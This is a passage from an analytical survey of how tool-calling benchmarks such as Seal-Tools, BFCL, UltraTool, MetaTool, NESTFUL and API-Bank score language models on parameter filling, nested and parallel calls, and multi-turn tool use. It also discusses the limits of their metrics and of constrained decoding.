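| 2024-03-15 | March 15, 2024 | 0 | 0.00 | depends on the tool's code | passes if listed |

Edit distance gives a score of 0.90 to a booking for the wrong day and 0 to a booking for the right day in another format. Turning "2024-03-15" into "March 15, 2024" takes 14 edits, the full length of the longer text. So edit distance does badly on the problem that Huang and colleagues chose it to solve. It works better for free text, such as a meeting title, where a few different characters rarely change the meaning.

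Exact matching rejects the wrong date, but it also rejects two or three answers that would satisfy a user. BFCL's lists handle all four cases correctly if they include the acceptable alternatives. API-Bank's rule handles them without lists, but it works only for tools that someone has built, and it still rejects a sensible value if the tool's code is too strict about its input.

Other researchers have tried compromises. According to *From Text to Voice* (2026), the benchmark Confetti requires an exact match for tool names and for values that aren't text, and scores text values with AlignScore, a measure of whether two texts agree in meaning. Since schemas usually treat dates as text, whether Confetti catches the wrong booking date would depend on how sensitive AlignScore is to a single digit. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a study of failures in parameter filling, uses Rouge-L,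 a measure of shared wording, with a threshold of 0.8 for some kinds of failure. The threshold removes partial credit, but a long text with one crucial wrong word could still score above it.

### Separating filling from selection

A model can't fill in the parameters of a tool it never saw. In Seal-Tools' main results, a tool that the retriever misses therefore costs the model that tool's parameters too. Wu and colleagues' test with only the needed tools, which uses the multi-tool requests, comes closer to measuring filling by itself:

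| Model | Tools in the prompt | Format accuracy | Tool recall | Parameter precision | Parameter recall | Parameter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | five retrieved | 95.38 | 73.01 | 68.11 | 65.49 | 66.77 |
| ChatGPT | only those needed | 94.06 | 92.82 | 80.94 | 85.22 | 83.02 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | five retrieved | 76.89 | 51.54 | 49.03 | 41.64 | 45.03 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | only those needed | 82.74 | 80.72 | 72.37 | 70.38 | 71.36 |

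ChatGPT's parameter F1 rose by 16 points when it was given only the needed tools instead of retrieved ones, but it hardly got better at filling in parameters. Its parameter recall was 90% of its tool recall with retrieved tools (65.49 / 73.01) and 92% with only the needed tools (85.22 / 92.82). These ratios are approximate, since tools with many parameters count for more, but they suggest that nearly all of the gain came from seeing and calling the right tools. The parameter F1 of 66.77 with retrieved tools therefore seriously understates how well ChatGPT fills in parameters.

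The test with only the needed tools also shows where ChatGPT's remaining losses came from. Its parameter recall fell short of 100% by about 15 points. About 6% of its answers were in the wrong format, which would account for 6 of those points if such answers score zero. It omitted very few tools in its readable answers, which cost about 1 more point. The remaining 8 or so came from calls to the right tool with missing or wrong parameters. (Some of these requests also need values from earlier calls, which adds a difficulty of its own.)

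Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of LLaMA2-7B for this test, and it had a parameter F1 of 93.95, compared with 71.36 for LLaMA2-Chat. But the training and test requests came from the same process, and they tend to state the parameter values outright, so the model mostly has to copy them.

Wu and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of their fine-tuned model from the main experiment, with retrieved tools. These are the shares of its errors in parameter filling:

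- In 7% of the errors, the model omitted a required parameter.
- In 9%, it added a parameter that the user hadn't mentioned.
- In 14%, it misunderstood the request or failed to convert a value into the format that the parameter needed.
- Most of the others, which make up about 70%, were cases where it extracted the wrong words from the request.

Only the omissions clearly break the schema. A model that adds an unmentioned but existing parameter, or copies the wrong city, still produces a valid call. These figures come from one small model, so the proportions may be quite different for a current one.

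Later models still lose points on parameters. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* reports that GPT-4-Turbo's F1 on Seal-Tools' single-tool requests was 94.86 for tool names and 88.55 when the parameters also had to be right. Adding a checklist of common errors to the prompt raised these scores to 96.00 and 89.37, but did not narrow the gap between them.

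Lee and colleagues, whose PA-Tool renames tools to suit a model, also tested more recent models on RoTBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool in 83.3% of the single-turn cases but supplied the right set of parameters in only 67.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.9% and 56.2%. Renaming improved tool selection more than it improved parameter choice. It raised Llama3.1-8B's selection score by 10.5 points and its parameter score by 1 point, or one case out of 105.

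### Sensitivity to format

The benchmarks require calls in different notations. Seal-Tools uses JSON, while API-Bank uses a Python-like notation, such as `[getTemperature(location='Shanghai')]`. A model that can use tools well may do badly on a benchmark just because it learned another notation. ToolLLaMA, which was fine-tuned on ToolBench, had a format accuracy of 13.44% and a parameter F1 of 1.61 on Seal-Tools. Mistral-7B, a much less specialized model, had 77.03% and 56.61. Wu and colleagues attribute ToolLLaMA's low scores to its training on a single dataset. That seems right, so we can learn almost nothing from its parameter F1 about whether it can find the right values.

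The *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package page lists format sensitivity tests in BFCL's fourth version, alongside tests of web search and memory. The Berkeley group reports the format results separately and gives them no weight in the overall score. A model that works in only one notation can therefore still rank highly, and a developer who uses another notation has to look at the separate results.

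*Notation Matters* (2026) reran about 2,040 BFCL tasks with the schemas and calls written in notations meant to use fewer tokens. The prompt explains the notation and shows a template for a call, and the program parses the model's whole response strictly. An answer with the right tool and values would therefore fail if the model wrote "Here is the call:" in front of it. This strictness is reasonable for software that has to run unattended, but a lower score in a new notation can come from answers that the program can't parse, wrong values or both. Reporting format accuracy next to the main score, as Seal-Tools does, would separate these causes.

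In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the study could change the notation of the schemas but not of the calls, because the checker accepts only Python calls there. The multi-turn scores therefore partly reflect how well a model writes Python calls.

### What constrained decoding fixes

Developers can prevent most format errors with constrained decoding. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In constrained decoding, a program uses the schema to find which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero.

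Once the model has opened the parameter list for getTemperature, the program allows only location, unit or time_of_day as parameter names, and it doesn't let the model close the list until location is there. For a parameter with a fixed set of options, it allows only those options. The call is therefore readable and schema-valid, unless the output hits a length limit before the call is complete. But location can be any text, so Beijing is as valid as Shanghai.

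*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) illustrates this with examples from BFCL's second version. The model, Dream-Instruct, is a diffusion model, which fills in text over several passes and not necessarily from left to right. Without constraints, it sometimes wrote prose instead of a call, used the wrong capitals in a parameter's name, misspelled a name or invented a function. Constrained decoding corrected all four of these examples. It didn't correct three others, in which the call was valid but a value differed from the reference. The examples were selected, so they don't show how common each kind of error is.

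*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of constrained decoding on BFCL's fourth version for four families of models, with five runs each. Constrained decoding made more outputs valid, but it changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for the Llama and Mistral models, whose outputs were all valid already. Because it only blocks invalid tokens, it should help weaker models most, and a strong model's remaining errors are mostly ones that it can't fix.

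ChatGPT's results on Seal-Tools give a rough idea of how much constrained decoding could help an older model. Given only the needed tools, ChatGPT had a parameter recall of 85.22%. If constrained decoding had made all of its answers readable, and the newly readable answers had been as good as the others, recall would have risen to about 91% (85.22 / 94.06), still about nine points short of 100%.

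Constrained decoding can also do harm. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that if a model must write one of ten tool names, it can no longer answer that no tool fits. It might then call a weather tool in reply to a legal question.

Required parameters create a similar risk. If the user hasn't named a city and the program won't let the model finish the call without one, the model has to guess a city, and the call will still be valid. The program therefore has to let the model ask a question before it starts a call.

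How developers combine constraints with reasoning can also affect the arguments. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), small models reasoned for up to 32 tokens before a program forced them to name one of the available functions. They always named the right one, and all the remaining failures were in the arguments. But the models had often begun to write the call while reasoning, and the program then inserted the beginning of a second one. This restart may have caused some of the argument errors, so they don't necessarily show how well these models fill in parameters.

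### Value errors that remain

Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete schemas. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example from Google Calendar. The description of the parameter maxResults limits the value to 250, but the schema sets no maximum, although schemas can express one. Constrained decoding therefore allows a value of 500. The schema's maintainer could fix this by adding one line.

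Other errors would survive a better schema:

| Error | Example | Could a stricter schema prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A limit appears only in the description | 500 for maxResults | yes, with a maximum |
| Right type, wrong kind of value | a company's name where the tool needs its stock code | partly, with a pattern for valid codes |
| A valid option that differs from the default | Fahrenheit, when the user named no unit and the gold answer has Celsius | no |
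| An optional parameter left out although the request implies it | no time of day, when the user asked about this morning | no, since other requests don't need it |
| A plausible but wrong value | a booking for March 16 in place of March 15 | no |

With constrained decoding, Dream-Instruct still made errors, including some with default options and omitted optional parameters. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, if a user in New York asks about the weather without naming a unit, Fahrenheit may be the better choice, and a gold answer that accepts only Celsius would be wrong.

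A wrong date is a clear error, but it can be detected only by checking the call against the user's request. *Getting the Parameters Right* argues that current methods let the model choose parameter values freely, and that training on example calls covers the hard cases only if the data includes them. Its method uses probes of a model's internal activations to guide training.

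## Combining several tools in one answer

Planning an evening out may take a restaurant search, a traffic check and a taxi booking, and the booking needs the address from the search. A model can make one call at a time, waiting for each result before deciding on the next, or it can write out all the calls before any of them runs and leave the surrounding program to execute them. API-Bank allows only the first approach, while Seal-Tools, UltraTool, MetaTool and most of BFCL test the second.

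Writing all the calls at once saves time, because the model answers once instead of three times and the program can run unrelated calls in parallel. But the model can't adjust later calls based on the results of earlier ones.

### Four kinds of combination

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes a combined answer as a graph. Each call is a point, and an arrow from one call to another means that the second uses the first one's result. The arrows can't form a loop, since no call can use its own result. The paper's definitions cover the first three kinds below. The fourth needs a separate definition, because one call's result determines whether another call happens.

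| Kind | What connects the calls | Example | Can a list written in advance express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | nothing | the temperature in Shanghai and in Beijing | yes, in any order |
| Sequential | the order, though no value passes between them | create a folder called Taxes, then move a file into it | yes, if the program runs the list in order |
| Nested | an output of one is an argument of a later one | find a restaurant, then send a taxi to its address | yes, with a placeholder for the address |
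| Conditional | a result decides whether a later call happens | call a taxi only if the traffic is light | no |

In the sequential example, the user has already named the folder, so the second call uses no output from the first and only has to run after it finishes.

The benchmarks cover these kinds unevenly:

| Benchmark | Items that combine calls | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Seal-Tools | 10,000 instances, 586 of them nested | each tool and each parameter |
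| UltraTool | 5,318 samples, many of them nested | each step of a finished plan |
| MetaTool | about 500 requests for a pair of tools | the names of the two tools |
| BFCL (single requests) | 440 items, all parallel | the whole item, right or wrong |

Huang and colleagues report a nested-call share of 39.61% for UltraTool. If that is a share of samples, about 2,300 samples contain nested calls, four times as many as in Seal-Tools.

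BFCL, Seal-Tools, MetaTool and UltraTool do not directly score the order of tool calls. BFCL is right to ignore order, since parallel calls have none. Seal-Tools' formulas count only calls and parameters, MetaTool compares sets of tool names, and UltraTool's plan fixes the order before the model starts. A model that moved a file before creating its destination folder could therefore lose no points on Seal-Tools.

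### Parallel calls in BFCL

BFCL's category names are easy to misread. As Popescu and colleagues explain, "Multiple" means the model sees several tools but needs only one call. "Parallel" means several calls to the same tool, and "Parallel-Multiple" means several calls with several tools to choose from.

One wrong call fails the whole item, so these scores should be lower than those for single calls even if making several calls is no harder. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 95.5% on items with one tool and one call, and 91.5% on the Parallel category. At 95.5% per call, it would get two calls right about 91% of the time (0.955² ≈ 0.91). If a typical Parallel item needs two or three calls, extra difficulty explains little of the drop.

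Popescu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B on a public set of function-calling examples. It scored 94.3% on single calls but 2.5% on parallel ones, presumably because it had learned to stop after one call. The version tuned by the model's developers scored 93.0% on single calls and 87.5% on parallel ones. On a benchmark with only single calls, the first model would have scored slightly higher.

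### Pairs of tools in MetaTool

MetaTool's multi-tool subtask is a similar test, but the model doesn't write any arguments. It reads a request that needs two of the 15 most popular tools and picks them from a list. In some requests the two tools work independently, and in others the use of one may depend on what the other returns, which Huang and colleagues call causal. They don't report scores for the two types separately, so we can't tell whether the dependent pairs are harder. Order doesn't affect the score, so a model asked to find a product and then research the company that makes it gets full credit even if it names the research tool first.

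The rest of the list consists of random tools that don't resemble the right ones, as in the reliability subtask. This makes the subtask fairly easy for a good model. ChatGPT found both tools in 88% of the requests, but found the one right tool among similar ones only 69% of the time. Huang and colleagues had chosen random tools because they considered the task hard enough already.

Each model took the test twice. In one version, the prompt let it choose no tool, one or two. In the other, the prompt told it to choose exactly two. These are percentages of requests:

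| Model | Free choice: both right tools | Free choice: only one tool, and a right one | Told to choose two: both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.28 | 3.03 | 88.53 |
| Vicuna-13b | 83.70 | 1.01 | 78.47 |
| Vicuna-33b | 48.69 | 48.49 | 91.15 |
| Llama2-7b | 35.69 | 21.98 | 57.34 |
| ChatGLM2 | 20.20 | 36.57 | 23.34 |

When Vicuna-33b could choose how many tools to use, it picked only correct tools in 97% of the requests (48.69 + 48.49), more often than ChatGPT, but in half of those it stopped after the first tool. When the prompt gave the number, it beat every other model. So it could identify the second tool, and its main failure was not detecting that the request needed one. Real users don't say how many tools their request needs, so the score without a given number is more useful.

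Huang and colleagues conclude that several models rely too much on being told how many tools to choose. The results for Vicuna-33b and Llama2-7b fit that conclusion, but Vicuna-13b did worse when it had to choose two.

### How Seal-Tools builds a nested request

When Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a complete instance with several tools in one go, the calls came out muddled. They therefore split the job into two steps:

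1. ChatGPT reads a list of tools with one-line descriptions and picks a few that belong together. In the prompt's example it has 14 to choose from and takes searchHotels, getHotelDetails and cancelHotelReservation.
2. A program turns the chosen tools into a template of calls with blanks for the values and a numbered placeholder for every output. ChatGPT fills in the blanks and writes a request to match.

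The prompt for the second step has its own example, a dinner outing. With the blanks filled in, the calls are:

| Tool | Parameters | Placeholders for its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| searchRestaurant | cuisine: Italian | API_call_0 |
| checkTrafficConditions | location: API_call_0; time_of_day: afternoon | API_call_1 to API_call_4 |
| callTaxi | pickup_location: Nanjing Road; destination: API_call_0 | API_call_5 to API_call_7 |

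API_call_0 stands for the restaurant's address, which isn't known until the search runs. A working system would run the search, replace each API_call_0 with the real address, and then run the other two calls.

The placeholders number the outputs, not the calls, despite their name. The traffic tool returns four outputs (the traffic level, the travel time, the average speed and any incidents), so it takes four numbers. A model that listed the taxi before the traffic check would shift those numbers. That does no harm here, because only API_call_0 appears as an argument. In another instance, a model could list the calls in a different but equally good order and refer to the right output by a number that differs from the one in the gold answer.

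The prompt tells ChatGPT to use earlier outputs as arguments whenever possible. Even so, only about 6% of the multi-tool instances turned out nested.

### A nearly perfect score for an unfinished task

Suppose a model gets the restaurant search and the traffic check right but leaves out the taxi. The gold answer has three calls, so the model's precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its tool F1 is 80. The model supplied three of the gold answer's five parameters, all correctly, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/5 and its parameter F1 is 75. Both scores are fairly high even though the user has no taxi to the restaurant.

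A model that made all three calls but gave API_call_1 as the taxi's destination would score even higher, with a tool F1 of 100 and a parameter F1 of 80. API_call_1 is the traffic level, so the destination would be "heavy" instead of a place.

The request also asks for a ride only "if the traffic is favorable", but the gold answer includes the taxi call regardless. In the graph, arrows run from the restaurant search to the traffic check and the taxi call, but no arrow connects those two, so a program following the graph could order the taxi before the traffic report came back.

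A careful model might make the first two calls and wait for the traffic information before deciding whether to call the taxi. It would get the same 80 and 75 as a model that left out the taxi by mistake. A list of calls can't express the condition. A short program with an "if" statement could, and a model that waits for results could act on it, but Seal-Tools accepts neither.

The example has other faults. The user asks for a rental car and gets a taxi, although the list of tools in the prompt for the first step includes reserveRentalCar. The user also asks for a restaurant with good reviews, but the gold call leaves searchRestaurant's minimum rating parameter empty. This is a demonstration for ChatGPT and not necessarily a test item, so it doesn't show how many test items have such faults. But ChatGPT wrote the test items by imitating it.

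UltraTool avoids the difficulty with conditions by instructing GPT-4 not to use if-then logic when it makes requests harder. This keeps the gold answers clean, but it leaves out conditional requests, which people make often.

### Results on nested requests

Wu and colleagues report nested results for only three models, without ChatGPT or GPT-4. LLaMA2-Chat had a parameter F1 of 35.90. These are the figures for the other two, next to their results on multi-tool requests in general:

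| Model | Requests | Tool recall | Parameter recall | Parameter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | all multi-tool | 57.36 | 48.81 | 55.63 |
| Mistral-7B | nested | 57.67 | 36.94 | 43.20 |
| Seal-Tools' fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | all multi-tool | 76.61 | 69.02 | 71.94 |
| Seal-Tools' fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | nested, seen in training (501) | 86.61 | 75.43 | 77.12 |
| Seal-Tools' fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | nested, unseen (85) | 81.08 | 66.02 | 66.83 |

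Mistral-7B found almost the same share of the tools in both sets of requests, but its parameter recall was 12 points lower on the nested ones. So the extra difficulty seems to lie in passing values from one call to the next.

Wu and colleagues report a combined nested score of 75.70 for the fine-tuned model, but 501 of the 586 instances had been in its training data. Its score of 66.83 on the other 85 is the fair measure of how it handles new requests. This is 5 points below its score on multi-tool requests in general, though with only 85 instances, chance could account for much of the gap.

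The retriever is a likely reason the model reached only 77.12 on instances it had already seen. During training, Wu and colleagues added any tool the retriever had missed to the prompt. They didn't do this in the test, so the prompt could lack a tool that a familiar request needed.

Nested instances make up about 4% of Seal-Tools. A model could fail nearly all of them without much effect on its main score.

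### Planning in UltraTool

In UltraTool's planning test, the model sees the user's request but no tools, and writes a numbered tree of steps. One reference plan for ordering food is roughly to find the ordering service, choose the first dish, choose the second, submit the order and get an order ID, check the order with that ID, and pay. The fifth step uses the order ID from the fourth, so a plan can contain a nested call before the model has seen any tools.

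GPT-4 judges the plan in the same way as a created tool, but on six dimensions: accuracy, completeness, executability, grammar, structure and efficiency. A score of about 80 again means an answer as good as the reference. These are some of the results on the Chinese data:

| Model | Completeness | Executability | Grammar | Efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.53 | 78.31 | 81.21 | 78.60 | 76.39 |
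| Qwen-72B | 74.25 | 76.23 | 80.83 | 77.30 | 73.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.50 | 70.77 | 81.48 | 69.68 | 66.18 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 59.41 | 62.68 | 81.47 | 62.11 | 57.54 |

All four models write equally grammatical plans, but the weaker models leave things out. LLaMA2-7B scored only 46.44 overall. When given the food order, it replied that it would be happy to help and asked the user to provide the question.

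The planning test separates models much less than UltraTool's other tests do. On the English data, all 14 planning scores lie between 60 and 74, while the scores for choosing the right tool for a step run from 2 to 89. LLaMA2-7B, which scored lowest at choosing tools, got 65.44 for planning. Part of the reason is that a plan is plain text, so a missing bracket can't reduce a model's score to zero. The judge may also be lenient.

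The references also have a peculiar style, because GPT-4 revised them under instructions that required a step to gather information before every tool call and a step to look at the result afterwards. A reference for creating a file therefore has three steps, though only the middle one creates the file. The tested model sees one example of this style but isn't told the rule. If it writes only the step that matters, the judge could reasonably give it a higher score for efficiency and a lower one for completeness.

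### When every stage starts from the right answer

A model's plan is useful only if the later steps work with it, but UltraTool never tests this. Apart from the planning test, every test starts from a correct plan, and the parameter test also supplies the right tool for each step.

UltraTool scores a model's plan and then gives the model a complete one, so errors never carry forward. If a plan for booking a hotel leaves out the search for available rooms, the model loses some marks for planning and then receives a plan with the search restored. In real use, everything after the missing search would go wrong because the booking call would have no room to book. Preventing errors from carrying forward is the main weakness of the design, since early mistakes that spoil later steps are a large part of what makes long tasks difficult.

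There are still good reasons for the design. If models worked from their own plans, one that planned badly would fail everything else too, and its developers wouldn't learn whether it can choose tools. UltraTool's scoring program also matches answers by the name of the step, and a model's own plan would have different steps with different names. A test of the whole chain would have to score the final result instead, but UltraTool's tools can't produce one.

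The published scores still allow a rough estimate of how often a model would get several stages right. On the Chinese data, GPT-4 correctly judged for every step whether it needed a tool in 60.70% of the samples, and chose every tool correctly in 80.70%. All the tests use the same 1,000 samples, so the share in which it got both right must be between 41.4% (if the failures overlapped as little as possible) and 60.70% (if they overlapped as much as possible). If the failures were independent, the share would be about 49%. These figures don't count errors in the plan or the arguments.

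Errors tend to cluster in the same samples. GPT-4 chose the right tool for 89.22% of the steps. If its errors were independent, it would get about 73% of whole samples right (0.8922^2.74, at an average of 2.74 calls per sample), but it got 80.70% right. Qwen-72B and Mistral-7B also did better than they would with independent errors, at 72% against 64% and 59% against 45%, respectively.

This comparison is approximate because 2.74 is an average over the whole dataset, and the 1,000 test samples may differ. Samples also vary in length, which raises the expected figure, probably by no more than a point or two. Bad formatting can make all the steps in an answer fail together, but all of GPT-4's answers in this test were readable. The most likely explanation is that some samples are harder, for instance because two tools on the list look alike and several steps depend on telling them apart. Errors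 that cluster within one stage, starting from a correct plan, don't show how far a mistake would spread from one stage to the next.

UltraTool scores nested arguments in the parameter test. When a value comes from an earlier call, the model puts a placeholder in angle brackets and chooses its wording. If the scoring program compares values by edit distance, a wrong reference can score higher than a right one. For example, if the gold value is `<order ID>`, `<order number>` gets 0.57, while `<hotel ID>`, which refers to the wrong thing, gets 0.60.

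### Newer benchmarks of nested calls

Several of the people behind Seal-Tools later built NesTools, a 2024 benchmark of nested calls. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), from IBM, is larger and has longer chains. It contains 1,861 requests, all with working tools. In its 2025 version, 1,415 of the requests are math word problems that use 40 tools and take 5.1 calls on average. The other 446 combine general programming functions and take 2.1 calls on average.

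In one of the problems, an artist wants to paint a circle on a square poster 3.4 feet wide, and the circle should cover half of the poster. The model has to find the radius:

| Label | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| var_0 | square_area(3.4) | 11.56 |
| var_1 | divide(var_0, 2) | 5.78 |
| var_2 | divide(var_1, pi) | 1.84 |
| var_3 | sqrt(var_2) | 1.3564 |

The model writes all four calls without seeing the results. It labels each call and refers to an earlier output by label and name, as in `$var_0.result$`. Unlike Seal-Tools' numbering, these references stay correct when the order of the calls changes.

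NESTFUL's strict score, full match, requires the same calls with the same arguments as the gold answer. Its practical score, win rate, requires that the calls run and produce the right final answer. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) had a full match of 28% and a win rate of 60%. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, had 29% and 60%. So at least half of GPT-4o's successes used calls or arguments that differed from the gold answer. For example, a model could multiply the poster's area by 0.5 instead of dividing it by 2. That answer would lose points under a scoring rule like Seal-Tools', which compares calls with a gold list.

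For a few models, the full-match score is higher than the win rate, although calls identical to the gold calls should produce the gold answer. The matching probably doesn't check something that affects the result when the calls run, perhaps the labels.

On NESTFUL, the best four models succeeded about 75% of the time when only one call depended on another, but their win rates fell sharply with two or more dependencies. They also did worse when a call needed the outputs of two other calls rather than one. Some failures come from the notation, since the open models had never seen these labels in training. DeepSeek-V3's win rate rose from 43% to 60% when the prompt had three examples instead of one.

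Popescu and colleagues ran newer small models on both BFCL and NESTFUL in 2026:

| Model | BFCL, one tool and one call | BFCL, Parallel | BFCL, Parallel-Multiple | NESTFUL win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 29.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

Qwen3-8B handles parallel calls well but fails two thirds of the nested tasks. NESTFUL's longer answers explain only a small part of this gap. At 95.5% accuracy per call, an answer with 4.36 calls, NESTFUL's average, would be fully correct about 82% of the time. The word problems and unfamiliar notation also make the tasks harder, so nesting doesn't account for all of the remaining gap. But a high score in BFCL's parallel categories is not evidence that a model can pass values between calls.

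Ouro-2.6B did worse than Qwen3-8B on parallel calls but better on nested ones, with about a third of the parameters. Ouro is a looped model, which runs its layers several times before writing each token. In one example, a smaller Ouro model had to turn a list of numbers into text and then clean up the text. After one pass, it wrote a single call to a tool that didn't exist. After two, it wrote both calls, but the first still used a nonexistent tool and the reference between the calls was invalid. After three, the answer was correct. All of these models are small, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models handle nested calls.

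The names of outputs and inputs also affect the difficulty. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) describes FuncGenBench, which uses artificially generated functions so that none can have appeared in a model's training data. The test turned out to be too easy when an output and the input it feeds had the same name, since a model could match the words. In real software the names rarely match. FuncGenBench therefore links functions by type and uses subtypes to determine which ones fit. For example, many functions might take an employee, but one that counts the people someone manages needs an employee who is a manager.

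*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) measured the effect of depth alone. The models read a list of one-line functions, such as lamp(x) = x + 2 and door(x) = lamp(x) + 3, and had to evaluate chains like door(4), which is 9. Accuracy was between 88 and 100% with one function to work out, at most 52% with four, and at most 15% with eight. This is only indirect evidence about tool use, because the models did the arithmetic themselves, whereas a model that writes a nested call needs to know where a value will come from and can leave the calculation to the tool.

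Breaking the chain up didn't reliably help. Three of the models did worse on chains of two functions when they solved one function per answer (37 to 59% correct) than when they solved both at once (43 to 72%). Basu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar change on NESTFUL, letting models see each result before making the next call. The win rate rose from 7% to 30% for Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, and from 43% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3, but fell from 16% to 7% for Hammer2.0-7b, a small model built for function calling. Mixtral may have improved partly because it no longer had to write the labels.

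## Calling tools over several steps, with results coming back

In most real use, a model makes a call and reads the result before deciding what to do next. A restaurant search may return an address, which the model can pass to a taxi tool. It may also return an empty list, in which case the model has to widen the search or ask the user about another cuisine. Or it may return an error message because the date was in the wrong format. The user can also change the plan halfway through.

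Seal-Tools, UltraTool and MetaTool have no working tools, so a model never gets real results back. A placeholder like API_call_0 always stands for a successful result. API-Bank runs the calls, and so does BFCL in the parts added in its third and fourth versions. Those parts make up 70% of BFCL's overall score, according to EvalScope.

### API-Bank's hardest level

At the Plan+Retrieve+Call level, the user states a whole task in one sentence, and the model starts with only API Search. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know a financial analyst's monthly salary after taxes:

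| Step | The model's call | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a search for "GetOccupationSalary" | the schema of that tool |
| 2 | GetOccupationSalary, for a financial analyst | 100,000 |
| 3 | a search for "TaxCalculator" | the schema of that tool |
| 4 | TaxCalculator, with a salary of 100,000 | 70,000 |

The model then replies that the monthly salary after taxes is $70,000. The $100,000 is surely a yearly figure, so the right answer is under $6,000. All four calls are fine, so scoring only the calls would miss that the reply is twelve times too high. The searches are also suspiciously good, since a model that has never seen the tools would have to guess their exact names.

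In other API-Bank dialogues, the model's calls change a database. In one, a user wants a reminder about a sales report. The model asks for the user's name and password, exchanges them for an access token, and passes the token to AddReminder along with the text and time. The last call is correct if it makes the same change to the database as the gold call.

GPT-4 scored 70.00% at this level, compared with 37.04% at the supposedly easier Retrieve+Call level. The other models scored lower at this level than at Retrieve+Call, with GPT-3.5 falling from 38.52% to 22.00% and Lynx from 30.37% to 20.00%.

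The level has only 50 dialogues. If each counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's 70% is about 57% to 83%. The interval around its 37.04%, apparently 50 of 135 calls, is about 29% to 45%. The intervals don't overlap, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the reversal.

Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is especially good at reasoning and planning. That could explain why it beat GPT-3.5 by 48 points, but not why it did so badly at Retrieve+Call, since a model that can find and use several tools in a row should be able to find and use one.

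The prompts may explain more. The planning-level prompt includes a complete example, in which a model searches for a calculator and then uses it twice, and an instruction to write one call and wait for the result. The general prompt that Li and colleagues print for testing calls has neither. The planning prompt therefore addresses failed searches and unreadable calls, which together made up about 86% of the GPT-4 errors they analyzed.

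GPT-3.5 was presumably given the same example and still did worse, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-4 may have made better use of the example. Testing both levels with the same prompt would have settled the question. Until someone does that, it isn't safe to treat API-Bank's three levels as steps of increasing difficulty.

### BFCL's simulated systems

BFCL's multi-turn tests use eight simulated systems. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code of BFCL's checker and counted 128 functions in them:

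| System | Examples of what the functions do | Functions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | search, move and delete files | 18 | 50 |
| Trading account | place and cancel orders | 20 | 50 |
| Travel booking | book and cancel flights | 18 | 50 |
| Vehicle control | fill the tank, press the brake pedal | 22 | 50 |
| Messaging | send and delete messages | 10 | 40 |
| Social network | post, comment, repost | 14 | 39 |
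| Support tickets | open and resolve tickets | 9 | 31 |
| Calculator | means, logarithms | 17 | 25 |

BFCL's base set has 200 conversations. The counts for each system add up to 335 because many conversations use two systems. On average, a base conversation has 3.7 user turns and 5.7 reference calls. BFCL's developers wrote all the user messages in advance, so the messages don't change in response to what the model does.

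After each user turn, the checker takes two copies of the systems in the same starting condition. It runs the model's calls on one and the reference calls on the other. The turn passes if both of these conditions hold:

1. **State check:** the two copies end up with the same public data, such as the same files or the same fuel level.
2. **Result check:** everything that the reference calls returned in this turn also appears among the results that the model has received so far, in any order.

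BFCL needs both the state check and the result check because many calls only read information. If the user asks for a stock price, making the right call leaves the account in the same state as making no call, so only the result check can distinguish the two. The calculator never changes any state, so only the result check can test its calls.

### One conversation, turn by turn

This invented conversation uses BFCL's vehicle system and follows the format of its missing-function set, in which the model doesn't have a function when it first needs it:

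| Turn | The user's message | What a good model does | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far is it from San Francisco to San Jose? | looks up both zip codes, then estimates the distance | the zip codes and the distance |
| 2 | Fill up the tank before I go. (The function for this is missing.) | changes nothing and explains the problem | the car, which must be unchanged |
| 3 | A standard message announces that more functions are available. | fills the tank | the fuel level |
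| 4 | Now start the engine. | tries, gets an error because the brake isn't pressed, presses it and tries again | the engine and the brake |

The failed attempt in turn 4 does not count against the model. The checker looks for the reference results among the model's results and ignores the extra error message, so a model can make a mistake, read the error and still pass.

In turn 1, a model could supply both zip codes without looking them up and estimate the distance correctly. It would still fail the result check, because the look-up results would be missing. The state check accepts any way of reaching the right outcome, but the result check requires the model to collect the same information as the reference.

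Turn 3 is harder than it might seem, because the model has to notice that the missing function has been added and go back to the earlier request. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these conversations as ones in which no available function can do what the user wants, but that is true only until the missing function is added.

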